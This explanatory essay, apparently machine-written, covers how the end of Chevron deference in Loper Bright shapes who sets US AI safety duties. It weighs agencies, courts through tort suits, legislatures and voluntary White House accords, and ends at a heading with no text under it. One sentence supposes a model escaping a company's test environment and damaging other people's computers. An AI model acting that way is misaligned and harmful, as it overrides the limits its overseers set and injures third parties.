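# Will US courts, rather than regulators, set AI safety rules after Chevron?

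## How US agencies make law, and what the end of Chevron changed

American law puts no single body in charge of artificial intelligence (AI). A safety duty, a legal obligation to test, design, monitor, restrict or warn about an AI system to prevent harm, can come from Congress or a state legislature through a statute, from a federal agency through a regulation, or from a court deciding a lawsuit. On June 28, 2024, the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* shifted the balance between agencies and courts by ending Chevron deference, the rule under which federal courts had for forty years accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges now decide for themselves what such a statute means.

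Chevron deference covered only part of what agencies do. It mattered a great deal when an agency wrote a regulation that extended an old statute to a new technology, and hardly at all when an agency took a company to court. How much the end of Chevron shifts the power to set safety duties from regulators to judges therefore depends on how regulators choose to act.

### The tools an agency has

Congress creates federal agencies by statute, and an agency has only the powers that its statutes give it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), for example, polices unfair or deceptive business practices, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets the procedures that agencies must follow and the grounds on which a court may set aside their actions.

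Rulemaking is an agency's most powerful tool. The agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments, responds to the important ones and issues a final rule with the force of law. That rule binds every company it covers, including those that took no part in the process and those founded later. But rulemaking is slow. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, gives the example of the federal limit on fine particles in the air, where changing one number took three years, 700,000 comments and a 200-page preamble. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, fear that such procedures are too burdensome for a technology that moves as fast as AI.

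An agency can instead bring an enforcement action, a case against a particular company for breaking an existing law. Some of these cases go to a federal court and others to administrative law judges, agency officials who hold hearings. The outcome binds the company in the case, and other companies study it to predict what the agency or the court will do next. A decision by a court of appeals is also binding precedent for the trial courts below it.

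Many enforcement actions end in a consent order, a settlement that binds the company that signs it but not its competitors. The order may require years of testing or outside audits, even though no court has decided whether the agency read the statute correctly.

Agencies also publish guidance, such as policy statements, manuals and letters, to explain how they understand the law. Guidance doesn't bind anyone outside the agency. An agency can also file an amicus ("friend of the court") brief in a lawsuit between other people, often to explain how it reads a statute. The brief isn't binding either, and if the judge agrees with it, only the ruling has legal force.

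### Rules or cases: the Chenery decision

An agency with the power both to write rules and to decide cases can largely choose which to use, as the U.S. Supreme Court established in *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1947). While the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was reviewing plans to reorganise a utility holding company, the company's managers bought preferred stock that would have converted into more than 10 percent of the new company's common shares. The SEC refused to allow the conversion, although nobody alleged fraud and no rule forbade the purchases.

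In 1943 the Court rejected the SEC's first order because the agency had relied on court-made principles of fairness that did not support it. The SEC then reached the same result based on the statute and its own experience with reorganisations, and the Court upheld the new order. Justice Frank Murphy wrote that an agency should fill the gaps in a statute by general rule as far as possible. But he said it must be able to work case by case when it could not have foreseen a problem, knows too little about it to fix a hard rule, or finds it too varied for any rule to cover. The managers complained that the new standard applied to what they had already done. Murphy replied that every case on a new question has that effect, whether a court or an agency decides it, and that one has to weigh the unfairness against the harm of allowing the conduct.

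Murphy's reasons in *Chenery* for letting agencies make law case by case apply about as well to chatbots as to utility holding companies. Lawson and Postell (2024), however, argue that this kind of lawmaking raises constitutional questions serious enough to justify a strong presumption against it. They call the foundations of the 1947 opinion flimsy, noting that only four Justices joined it. *Chenery* also covers only cases that an agency decides itself. When an agency sues in federal court, the judge decides what the law requires, and the agency argues its position as a party.

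### From Chevron to Loper Bright

Rules and in-house decisions are lawful only if the underlying statute allows them, and statutes are often unclear. The case that gave Chevron deference its name concerned the Clean Air Act, which required permits for new or modified "stationary sources" of pollution. It was unclear whether the phrase meant each piece of equipment in a plant or the whole plant. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) chose the whole plant, so a company needed no permit if it offset new emissions from one machine with cuts at another. An environmental group sued and lost in 1984.

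The Supreme Court's test in Chevron had two steps. The judge first used the ordinary tools of interpretation to see whether Congress had directly addressed the question, and if so, Congress's answer governed. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge asked whether the agency's reading was permissible. If it was, the judge had to accept it, even if another reading seemed better. The test rested on the presumption that when Congress leaves a gap in a statute that an agency administers, it wants the agency to fill the gap.

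*What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* (Bullock, 2024) illustrates the second step with a case about motors. A statute let the Department of Energy set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", and the department applied it to motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers objected that motors between 1 and 3 horsepower were too powerful to count as small. The court found the word ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, so it upheld the standard. Without Chevron deference, the court would have had to decide for itself which motors counted as small.

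The Chevron doctrine was narrower than its fame suggests. Bamberger, Boccuzzi and Baldwin point out in *After Chevron* that it changed the result only when a court disagreed with an agency's reading of a statute but found that reading reasonable. *United States v. Mead* (2001) had largely confined the doctrine to rules that went through public comment and to formal in-house decisions. The Supreme Court had not deferred to an agency under Chevron since 2016. Lower courts continued to apply it, however, and the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which hears a large share of challenges to agencies, did so routinely.

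In *Loper Bright*, fishing vessel operators challenged a National Marine Fisheries Service requirement that they pay for the observers who monitored their catch. The appeals court in Washington upheld the requirement as a reasonable reading of an ambiguous fisheries statute. The U.S. Supreme Court took the case, with a companion case from New England, only to reconsider Chevron. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six Justices, based the Court's answer on the Administrative Procedure Act, which directs the reviewing court to decide "all relevant questions of law". The Act prescribes deferential review for an agency's findings of fact and policy choices, but not for its reading of statutes.

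Roberts also rejected the presumption that Congress wants agencies to resolve ambiguities in the statutes they administer. He wrote that many ambiguities are accidents of drafting rather than grants of power. Courts routinely find the best reading of ambiguous statutes in cases that don't involve agencies, and he said they should do the same when an agency is a party, because "if it is not the best, it is not permissible." Earlier decisions that upheld particular agency actions under Chevron remain good law, and their reliance on Chevron is not enough reason to overturn them.

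### Justice Kagan's example

Justice Elena Kagan raised AI at the U.S. Supreme Court's hearing in *Relentless v. Department of Commerce* (2024), the companion case, five months before the decision. She guessed that AI would be the subject of the next big piece of legislation. She asked Roman Martinez, counsel for the fishing companies, to suppose that Congress passes an AI bill and puts an agency in charge. The bill would have to leave gaps, she said, because Congress "can hardly see a week in the future" on this subject. She asked whether Congress would want courts or the agency to fill them.

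Martinez answered that Congress wants courts to decide law and leave policy alone, and that finding the best reading of a statute is law. Kagan replied that the questions would be full of policy. She said Congress knows that judges are not competent to answer everything that will come up about AI, and wants the answers from people who understand the subject, consult the public and report to an elected President. Martinez called this account of what Congress wants a fiction, citing an article Kagan had written twenty years earlier. Kagan said "fictional" was just academic speak for "presumed". Martinez conceded that AI was "a trickier example" than fishing.

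In her *Loper Bright* dissent, Justice Kagan wrote that she expected courts to control questions about climate policy, the health-care system and AI from then on, including "What rules are going to constrain the development of A.I.?" Chief Justice Roberts responded to the concern that judges lack expertise by arguing that they do not decide technical questions blindly, because the parties know the subject, outsiders file briefs, and courts can draw on the agency's experience.

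Justice Thomas, who joined the majority, has since expressed a doubt about the Court's competence close to Kagan's. According to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Needs Congress to Help on AI, Clarence Thomas Says* (2026), he told a university audience that the Court would have "some challenges with AI", adding "I don't even know what that is." He wanted Congress to legislate more clearly, whereas Kagan wanted courts to defer to agencies.

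Kagan limited her example to gaps where there was "not an explicit delegation". Where Congress does delegate explicitly, much of her disagreement with the majority disappears.

### What an agency can still rely on

In an express delegation, a statute gives an agency discretion to define a term or fill in details. One of Roberts's examples was a nuclear safety law that requires companies to notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of any defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard", as the Commission's own regulations define that phrase. Broader words such as "appropriate" and "reasonable" can also give an agency discretion. Courts still interpret these statutes independently to determine the limits of the delegation. Within those limits, they check only that the agency engaged in reasoned decision-making.

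After the end of Chevron, a court reviewing a formal agency proceeding must still accept the agency's factual findings if substantial evidence supports them. For example, if an agency finds after a formal hearing that a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice to a tenth of the people who asked for it, the court does not rehear the evidence.

When a statute is unclear and does not delegate the question to an agency, courts now give the agency's reading Skidmore weight. The name comes from a 1944 case about whether employees' waiting time counted as working time, in which the Court drew on the views of a Labor Department official. Those views were not binding, and their weight depended on the care behind them, the quality of the reasoning, their consistency over time, and whatever else gave them "power to persuade, if lacking power to control". Roberts added that an agency's view is especially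 useful if it dates from about the time of the statute and has not changed since.

That last factor is awkward for AI, because an agency that applies the FTC Act's 1938 ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" to a companion chatbot cannot point to a view it held in 1938. Its reading has a stronger claim to weight when it rests on facts the agency has studied, such as how often a safeguard fails. *A New Age Dawns on First Street* (Mulvey and Pepson, 2026) lists how much weight "due respect" carries among the questions left unresolved after *Loper Bright*. Kagan had predicted that judges who used to disagree about what counts as ambiguous would next disagree about what respect requires.

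A separate doctrine covers an agency's reading of its own regulations. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), five Justices kept the rule that courts defer to such readings, but limited it sharply. The judge must first exhaust the usual tools of interpretation and find the regulation truly ambiguous. The agency's reading must also be reasonable, represent its official position, draw on its expertise and reflect its considered judgment.

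Even this deference may not last. In April 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear *Beaird v. United States*, on whether judges must still defer to the official commentary on the federal sentencing guidelines. The courts of appeals disagree, according to *SCOTUS to Decide Effect of Kisor on Sentencing Guidelines* (2026). The federal government defended deference within *Kisor*'s limits in its brief (United States, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in its *Amicus Brief Beaird v. United States*, urged the Court to overrule *Kisor* outright and leave agencies with only *Skidmore* weight. The case was still pending in late August 2026.

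### Why rules lost more than lawsuits

The following table sets the forms of agency action side by side, roughly in order of the deference each now receives.

| What the agency produces | Whom it binds | Its reading of the law in court before June 2024 | Since June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule under an express delegation | Every company it covers | Stands if within the delegation and well reasoned | Same |
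| Agency's reading of its own regulation | Nobody by itself; the regulation binds | *Kisor* deference, if the conditions hold | Same, though *Beaird* puts it in question |
| Rule interpreting an unclear statutory word | Every company it covers | Chevron deference | Skidmore weight |
| Formal decision in an in-house case | The company in the case | Chevron deference | Skidmore weight |
| Guidance | Nobody outside the agency | Usually Skidmore weight | Skidmore weight |
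| Amicus brief about a statute | Nobody | Skidmore weight at most | Same |
| Complaint in a federal court | Nobody until the court rules | Little or none | Same |
| Consent order | The company that signs | No court decides the legal question | Same |

The end of *Chevron* changed only two rows of the table, those for rules that interpret an unclear word and for formal in-house decisions. An agency lawyer who sues an AI company in federal court has to convince the judge that the statute covers the company's conduct, just as one did in 2023. Agencies' litigating positions and amicus briefs generally received no *Chevron* deference, because they involved neither public comment nor a formal decision. A brief explaining the agency's own regulation could receive deference under a separate doctrine. In *Auer v. Robbins*, the 1997 case that *Kisor* narrowed, the Court deferred to such a brief from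 the Secretary of Labor. *Chevron* never applied to private lawsuits under state law for negligence or a defective product.

*Loper Bright* therefore affects the choice between rules and lawsuits indirectly. It made rules riskier to write without giving lawsuits any new legal force. A regulator choosing between the two now has less reason to spend three years on a rule.

### One safety rule under the old law and the new

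Suppose Congress passes a statute requiring the maker of any "hazardous" conversational program to test it for safety before release. The statute puts a commission in charge and lets it issue rules, but does not define "hazardous". After taking public comments, the commission issues a rule that any chatbot that holds open-ended conversations with minors is hazardous, because it has evidence that some of them encourage self-harm. A developer sues, arguing that "hazardous" in safety law means physically dangerous, as with chemicals and machinery, so the statute covers a program that operates equipment but not one that only talks.

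Before June 2024, a judge would probably have found that "hazardous" could have either meaning and moved to the second step. Because the commission's reading was reasonable, the judge would have had to uphold the rule, even if they agreed with the developer.

Under *Loper Bright*, the judge has to choose the better reading herself. She looks at dictionaries, at the words around "hazardous" and at how Congress has used it elsewhere. She also reads the commission's explanation and gives it weight to the extent that it persuades her, and its evidence on self-harm may well impress her. But if she concludes that the developer's reading is even slightly better, the rule is invalid for every chatbot that poses no physical danger. A judge in another part of the country might reach the opposite conclusion, and the disagreement could last until a higher court settles it.

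The end of Chevron has one advantage for the commission. Under Chevron, later commissioners could have switched to the developer's reading, since that was reasonable too. If a court now holds that the commission's reading is the best one, only Congress can change the statute's meaning. The next administration would then find it harder to undo the rule by reinterpreting the statute, although the agency might still repeal it on other grounds.

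If the statute instead covered any "hazardous conversational program, as the commission defines that term by regulation", and the same developer challenged the same rule, the judge would no longer decide what "hazardous" best means. She would ask whether the definition falls within the power Congress delegated, and whether the commission considered the evidence and explained its decision. A definition that included spreadsheets would fail the first test, and a rule that ignored strong evidence that testing does nothing for minors might fail the second. Open-ended chatbots with young users fall well within the delegated power, and the rule would stand even if the judge would have drawn the line elsewhere. Bullock suggests the same approach to a real drafting problem, in which Congress could give the Department of Commerce express discretion to define "frontier model", the usual term for the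 most capable AI systems.

Bullock mentions that Congress could also put a clause in the AI statute ordering courts to defer to the agency's reasonable readings, but this is less secure. Bamberger and colleagues see hints in Roberts's opinion that Congress could not constitutionally take the power of legal review away from courts, and Justice Thomas said in a separate opinion that Chevron deference violated the separation of powers.

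Suppose, finally, that the developer accepts the definition but says its product does not meet it because the conversations follow a script. Whether a given chatbot counts as open-ended is partly a question of fact and partly one of law. In her dissent, Kagan asked whether courts might still defer to agencies on such mixed questions, and doubted that the majority would allow it. The Supreme Court could have settled this in a dispute over appliance efficiency standards, but it sent the case back in June 2026 without resolving the question, after the government's lawyer confessed error (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *American Gas Association v. Department of Energy*, 2026).

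### Three other limits on agencies

The major questions doctrine is older than *Loper Bright* and may matter more for ambitious AI rules. Under it, an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide matters of vast economic or political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court held that the EPA's authority to identify the "best system of emission reduction" did not let it force a nationwide move away from coal. In 2023, the Court held that the words "waive or modify" did not authorize the cancellation of $430 billion in student loans.

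The latest case is *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), which *Modern Administrative Law, 2026 Supplement* (May and Myers, 2026) ranks beside *Loper Bright* as foundational. The Court held that a 1977 emergency statute allowing the President to "regulate" imports does not allow tariffs. Roberts invoked the major questions doctrine, but that part of his opinion lacked a majority, and other Justices reached the same result by ordinary interpretation. An agency that based a licensing system for AI models on a general consumer protection statute would have trouble under either approach. Chevron would not have helped the agency, since the Court had already stopped applying it to major questions. Mark and Scher conclude that government approval of models before release would need a new act of Congress.

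Challengers generally have six years to sue over a federal rule. In *Corner Post v. Board of Governors*, decided three days after *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court held that the six years start when the rule first injures the particular challenger. The case involved a truck stop that opened in 2018 and wanted to contest a 2011 Federal Reserve rule on debit-card fees. A new company can therefore challenge a rule issued decades before it was founded. Combined with *Loper Bright*, this makes it easier to challenge old regulations that agencies might want to apply to AI, especially those that no court has yet upheld.

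In *SEC v. Jarkesy*, decided the day before *Loper Bright*, the SEC had sought civil penalties for securities fraud before its own administrative law judge. The Court held that the defendant had a constitutional right to a jury, because the claim resembled the fraud suits that courts have always heard and the penalty was a remedy those courts would impose. An agency that wants to fine an AI company on a similar theory must now sue in federal court, where it cannot rely on *Chenery* to announce the governing standard.

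Caputo reads these rulings together with the Court's June 2026 decision on the President's power to fire FTC commissioners. In his account, the Court has been moving authority away from expert agencies and towards judges, juries, Congress and the President, whose decisions outsiders can more easily follow and attribute to someone. He agrees with the Court that government has become too hard to understand, but thinks its remedy removes expertise just as advanced AI makes it more necessary.

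## The competing answers to who will write AI safety rules

Caputo sees several institutions gaining authority from the expert agencies, and each has backers as the future source of AI safety duties. Plaintiffs' lawyers and some advocacy groups expect courts to set those duties. Other groups look to Congress or the states, and the Trump administration prefers agreements with the companies. Many lawyers think the agencies will keep the job and do more of it by suing.

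### The courts, because people can sue now

Less than a month after *Loper Bright*, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, called for product liability suits against AI developers. In its essay, Fergusson and Villegas Bravo (2024), in *It’s Time for Courts to Tackle AI Harms with Product Liability*, described federal AI regulation as "in limbo". Lawyers who sue AI companies make much the same case:

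1. Congress has passed little law on AI safety, and gridlock makes more of it unlikely soon.
2. No federal agency has AI as its main responsibility. The agencies that could stretch older statutes to cover it lost power in 2024 through *Loper Bright*, *Jarkesy* and *Corner Post*.
3. People whom an AI system has harmed can sue today under negligence law, product liability and state consumer protection law.
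4. Courts have already fitted these bodies of law to earlier technologies, such as factory machinery and cars.
5. Therefore the first binding AI safety duties will come from lawsuits.

The main federal statute specific to AI so far is the Take It Down Act, which covers intimate images published without consent, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). Ryan Clarkson, whose firm has sued several AI providers, told Axios that firms like his can act almost as "private attorneys general" while Washington is stuck. Ramakrishnan similarly argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that tort law, under which people sue over injuries, applies to a new technology automatically, before any legislature acts. Ramakrishnan expects tort law to govern the most advanced AI until stronger regulation arrives, and thinks ordinary negligence is the only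 part that clearly covers AI developers today.

A verdict can create a duty through the risk-utility test, which many courts use in product liability cases. Under this test, a maker is liable for leaving out a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it was likely to prevent. Fergusson and Villegas Bravo think AI developers would often fail this test, because better data controls, simple design changes and audits would have prevented many of the harms they list, such as families wrongly losing welfare benefits. Once a court has held that one developer should have run an audit, others have a reason to run one too.

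Some commentators expect litigation like the tobacco lawsuits of the 1990s, not just a gradual build-up of verdicts. Almost every state sued the tobacco industry in that decade, and the settlements cost hundreds of billions of dollars and changed how companies marketed and sold cigarettes. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, sees the same kind of litigation starting against chatbot companies, beginning with Florida's suit against OpenAI in June 2026. The comparison supports a narrower claim than it seems to, because the tobacco restrictions came from settlements that a few large manufacturers signed, rather than from a court's ruling on what a cigarette maker owes its customers. AI also has a few large developers, but it has many small ones too, and anyone can download some of the models.

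Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, argued in AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* that courts and states may lack the resources, knowledge and uniformity to set clear standards while safety practices are still changing. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, on a technology they consider useful. Plaintiffs would then have to show that a company was careless in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, and nobody has settled what careful developers do.

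Calo himself argues that negligence law can still push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security. Anat Lior of Drexel University told Axios that a court can assign blame without understanding the inside of a system. If a self-driving car runs a red light, the court may infer fault from that alone. Ramakrishnan would extend the idea to chatbots, so that a jury could find negligence solely from the fact that a model had encouraged a user's suicide. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, replied to Frazier that he understates both the limits of federal regulation and the advantages of liability. These are good answers to the worry that courts cannot assign blame, but they do less to show that the next developer could learn from a verdict which tests are enough.

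### The agencies, because suing is safer than regulating

The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Supreme Court Opens the Door* (2024) and the law firm McCarter & English both concluded that *Loper Bright* left more standing than early commentary suggested. Adam Levitin, a law professor who studies consumer finance, added a prediction about what agencies would do next in Credit Slips' *The Hydraulic Effect of Loper Bright Enterprises in Consumer Finance* (2024). Their combined argument runs as follows:

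1. *Loper Bright* left intact the powers that Congress grants in plain words and agencies' authority to find facts.
2. Existing statutes expressly authorize a large share of present and future regulation.
3. Some agencies also enforce broad bans, such as the one on unfair or deceptive practices, and can do so without writing a rule first.
4. For these agencies a new rule now carries more legal risk than a lawsuit against one company, which usually ends in a settlement.
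5. Therefore agencies will go on setting safety duties, more and more through enforcement.

Levitin called this a hydraulic effect, in which agencies that are blocked from making rules pursue the same goals by other means. He estimated that an agency needs more than two years to issue a rule, which industry then challenges before a hostile court in Texas. Even if the agency wins, four years may pass before the rule takes effect, and the delay alone often saves a company enough to cover the cost of its challenge. David Zaring of the Wharton School made the same forecast for banking, telling Bloomberg Law's *Bank Regulators to Lean on Enforcement as High Court Hits Rules* that regulators would turn to enforcement "because they’ll have a harder time writing rules". *Regulation by Enforcement*, an article in the *Southern California Law Review*, traces the practice to the New Deal, but suggests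 that recent decisions hostile to in-house cases may narrow agencies' freedom to choose how they regulate.

Levitin predicts gains for the FTC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the banking regulators, but not for every agency. He says the Food and Drug Administration and the workplace safety regulator mostly enforce their own rules, so a court that strikes down a rule also removes the power to enforce it. This matters for AI because, as New Lines Institute's *How the U.S. Should Regulate AI After the End of Chevron Deference* points out, no federal agency has specific authority over it. A ban on deceptive practices fairly easily covers a chatbot that misleads its users, but it fits less well when a model escapes from a company's test environment and damages someone else's computers, since the victim was never the company's customer.

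An agency must also want to act, and the current administration has used *Loper Bright* mainly to remove rules. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* reports that an executive order told agencies to review all their regulations, and that a later presidential memorandum cited recent Supreme Court opinions to justify this. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with AI misuse, in September 2026, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC.

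Levitin had allowed for this, expecting more enforcement "at least if they actually want to do things" and warning that the law would depend much more on who runs the agency. By his argument, inaction need not last, because new leaders can bring a case under an old ban without first spending years on a rule. Rulemaking hasn't stopped either. In Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Ryan Mulvey on Loper’s Impact on Rulemaking* (2026), Mulvey, whose foundation welcomed the end of Chevron, reports that agencies now draft with more attention to the statutory text and to whether a judge would agree with their reading. Such rules should be harder to overturn, although many of the 2025 actions the administration counted were deregulatory.

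### The legislatures, because lawsuits come too late

Ramakrishnan, who thinks tort law governs AI by default, is also among the firmest advocates of statutes. His reasons, together with those of the groups lobbying Congress, come to this:

1. Courts award damages after an injury, whereas some AI harms would be too large for any payment to repair.
2. The threat of damages gives a developer a reason not to look for dangers in its own models, or not to disclose them.
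3. It also loses its force once the likely harm exceeds everything the developer owns.
4. Somebody with legal power must therefore check developers' work before harm occurs, and a regime of that kind probably needs a new statute.
5. Therefore legislatures must write the central safety duties.

Ramakrishnan calls liability on its own inadequate and "in certain respects perverse". He finds the incentive against looking for dangers especially disturbing because developers know far more about their models than anyone else. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), by the policy analyst Allie Maloney, begins with Character.AI, a companion chatbot company that filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 after families blamed its products for teenagers' suicides. Maloney expects the technology to remain in use under licence, and notes that no federal law requires the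 next chatbot company to test its product for child safety. She wants Congress to impose a duty of care and require companies to publish the results of safety evaluations, with the courts as a backstop.

The New Lines Institute worries that judges who know little about AI will decide whether an agency's technical argument is persuasive. It recommends that Congress create an AI agency, give it explicit but flexible authority, and write at least part of Chevron deference into law.

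Those who want statutes disagree about which legislature should pass them. Arnold and Amdur (2026), in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid*, say that Congress must act and the states should not, because AI is central to national security and foreign relations. Rubenstein (2026), in *The Myth of Inevitability*, says that unless Congress acts, the states have a political opening and a moral duty to protect their citizens.

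The weak point in this argument is the assumption that legislators will write AI safety rules because they must. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, observes that members of the Congress elected in November 2026 want to regulate AI heavily, but that any bill must survive the veto of a President who prefers a light touch. Duball reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson considers the House's earlier AI proposals "rendered obsolete" by the technology and thinks consensus is elusive. A Justice Department task force also has orders to challenge state AI laws, according to JD Supra's *AI Trends for 2026*.

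Supporters of state laws can point out that California and New York already have laws requiring the developers of the most advanced models to adopt safety frameworks and report incidents. This rebuts the claim that statutes are not coming, at least for the states, though two state laws may not amount to the checks that Ramakrishnan has in mind. Some critics find such laws badly drafted. One defender replied in Lawfare, a legal publication, that no law is perfect and that if the better bills fail, the likely result is worse law or none.

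### Bargains between the White House and the companies

On September 29, 2026, six companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. They promised stronger internal controls and independent audits. Trump and the chief executives who stood beside him never set out a theory of who makes law, but what they told reporters that day amounts to an argument:

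1. Advanced models are so complex that outsiders can hardly inspect them.
2. The developers understand them, already police themselves, and see no conflict between safety and innovation.
3. Congress cannot agree on a law, and the President opposes one.
4. An agreement can commit the leading developers all at once, while federal law enforcement deals with those who misuse the technology.
5. Therefore the working rules will come from agreements between the government and the companies.

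Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, is more sympathetic. It describes the document as a start towards a self-regulation standard and in many ways a positive step, though one that leaves questions open.

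Trump's one-page AI safety agreement states no consequences for companies that break their promises, as The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reported, and Trump called it "morally binding". Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still define the scope of their own oversight. Maloney cites a finding that AI companies kept only half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. Secrecy makes it harder to check whether companies keep their promises. In September, a coalition letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked Trump to release a separate voluntary framework, under which the government reviews advanced models in confidence.

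Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters that the agreement "isn’t the only thing we will ever do" and called it a start. That is a fair reply if something firmer follows. A voluntary commitment alone is not a safety duty, because nobody can enforce it, but it could acquire legal force indirectly. A company that publicly promises outside audits and then skips them may face a claim that it deceived its customers, and a plaintiff in a negligence case could cite the promise as evidence of what a careful developer does. The companies know they may be sued. Duball notes that Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in the prospectus for its share offering.

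### Who will write the rules and who should

Several of these writers predict one outcome but recommend another. Ramakrishnan expects the courts to govern AI for now but wants legislatures to take over. Levitin expects more agency enforcement but thinks it is usually worse than rulemaking because it leaves other companies guessing what is allowed. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, attacks AI liability as a "litigation tax" that fails to make products safer. But it agrees with Clarkson about how much power the courts have, and quotes with approval the legal scholar George Priest's judgment that civil courts have become the most powerful regulatory institution of the modern state.

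Other arguments are only about what ought to happen. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, argues that American courts should hold the companies responsible. That argument would not be affected if judges dismissed every chatbot lawsuit next year, although the dismissals would badly undermine the prediction that courts will write the rules. Senator Eric Schmitt, writing in Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, says that no regulation should bind Americans without clear authority from Congress. Maloney also wants Congress to decide, but by passing a law, whereas Schmitt's principle is satisfied if Congress does nothing and no rule exists.

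The predictions also differ in timing, so some are easier to reconcile than they look. The retired judge Brian MacKenzie (2026), in *AI Tort Liability*, wrote only that courts may regulate AI first. Another Lawfare article examined tort law because adequate regulation probably needs Congress and may never come. A statute could also leave judges more to decide. On the same day in October 2026, a House Democrat proposed making it easier to sue AI developers, and the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee proposed a framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Under the House plan, judges and juries would still decide what a careful developer must do.

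### Where the views part

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much innovation is worth giving up for safety, and no court record will settle it. The rest comes down to six questions of fact and law:

1. How much does the loss of deference matter? The case for the courts assumes that it crippled the agencies, and the case for the agencies assumes that it did not.
2. Does an enforcement action create a general rule, or does it bind only the company that the agency sued?
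3. Do lawsuits yield definite duties, such as a particular test before release, or only settlements and findings that one company was careless?
4. Will statutes arrive before the courts have decided enough cases to matter?
5. Will the companies' legal defences, or federal preemption of state law, stop the lawsuits?
6. Can a lawsuit prevent harm that has not yet happened?

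## How agencies have fared in court without Chevron

People who expect courts to write AI safety rules assume that the end of Chevron severely weakened the agencies. *Loper Bright as Jurisprudence* (Desai, 2025) lists about a dozen commentators who saw the June 2024 decision that ended Chevron as a large transfer of power to judges. Desai expects little change, because judges still lack the time and expertise to redo an agency's work, and because the new test leaves room for most of what mattered under the old one. The lower courts have now decided enough cases for a rough check. If judges gained a lot of power from the decision, agencies should be losing more often.

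### Win rates before and after

*Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (Barnett and Walker, 2017) provides the best baseline. It covers 1,558 agency interpretations that federal appeals courts reviewed from 2003 through 2013 in decisions citing Chevron. The courts upheld 71 percent of them. Agencies won 77 percent of cases under Chevron, 56 percent under Skidmore and 38.5 percent when the court gave no deference, according to the Federalist Society's summary of the study, *Chevron Deference in the Circuit Courts*. A forecast based on the no-deference rate would have been that agencies would lose most of their cases after *Loper Bright*.

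Agencies have done better than that. *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm, 2026), published for the Center for Progressive Reform, a think tank that favours regulation, found that agencies won 52 of 91 cases, or 57 percent, in the first 14 months without Chevron. The study counted a win whenever the court agreed with the agency's reading of the statute, even if it struck down the rule for another reason. With a sample this small, chance alone could shift the figure by ten points either way, so the fall from 71 percent is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

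The results differ greatly according to how the court resolved the case:

| How the court resolved the case | Cases | Agency wins |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier decision under Chevron settled it | 5 | 5 (100%) |
| The statute was clear | 19 | 4 (21%) |
| The statute gave the agency discretion | 18 | 16 (89%) |
| The court chose the best reading, using Skidmore factors | 15 | 8 (53%) |
| The court chose the best reading without them | 34 | 19 (56%) |
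| All cases | 91 | 52 (57%) |

Goodwin and Holm suggest that agencies should try to persuade judges that their statutes are ambiguous, since agencies fare badly when a judge finds the statute clear. This would probably help less than it seems, because a judge who calls a statute clear is often explaining why the agency is wrong. A judge who finds that Congress granted discretion has nearly decided for the agency. The pattern was the same under Chevron, when agencies won 94 percent of the cases that reached the second step and only 39 percent of those that ended at the first.

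The last two kinds of case are more informative. Skidmore weight made no visible difference, although 15 cases are too few to rule out a modest effect. Agencies won 27 of the 49 cases (55 percent) in which the judge simply looked for the best reading, compared with 38.5 percent of the cases without deference in the older study. Before 2024, judges withheld all deference in only a small and unusual group of cases. Now they also withhold it from ordinary agency readings, many of which they would have accepted anyway.

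Mulvey, replying in the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026), takes the 57 percent as a sign of success because he thinks Chevron encouraged agencies to overstep their statutes. Government lawyers see even less change. Lindsay Clayton, who works on tax cases at the Justice Department, called agency win rates "pretty consistent" (Thomson Reuters, *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg Tsunami*). A department attorney said in January 2026 that appeals courts had mostly upheld agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes (Lucero, 2026, *Courts Back Agencies Despite Loper Bright Ruling, DOJ Says*). The department has an interest in saying this because it defends agencies in court, but its account fits the other figures reasonably well.

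### New rules fare much worse

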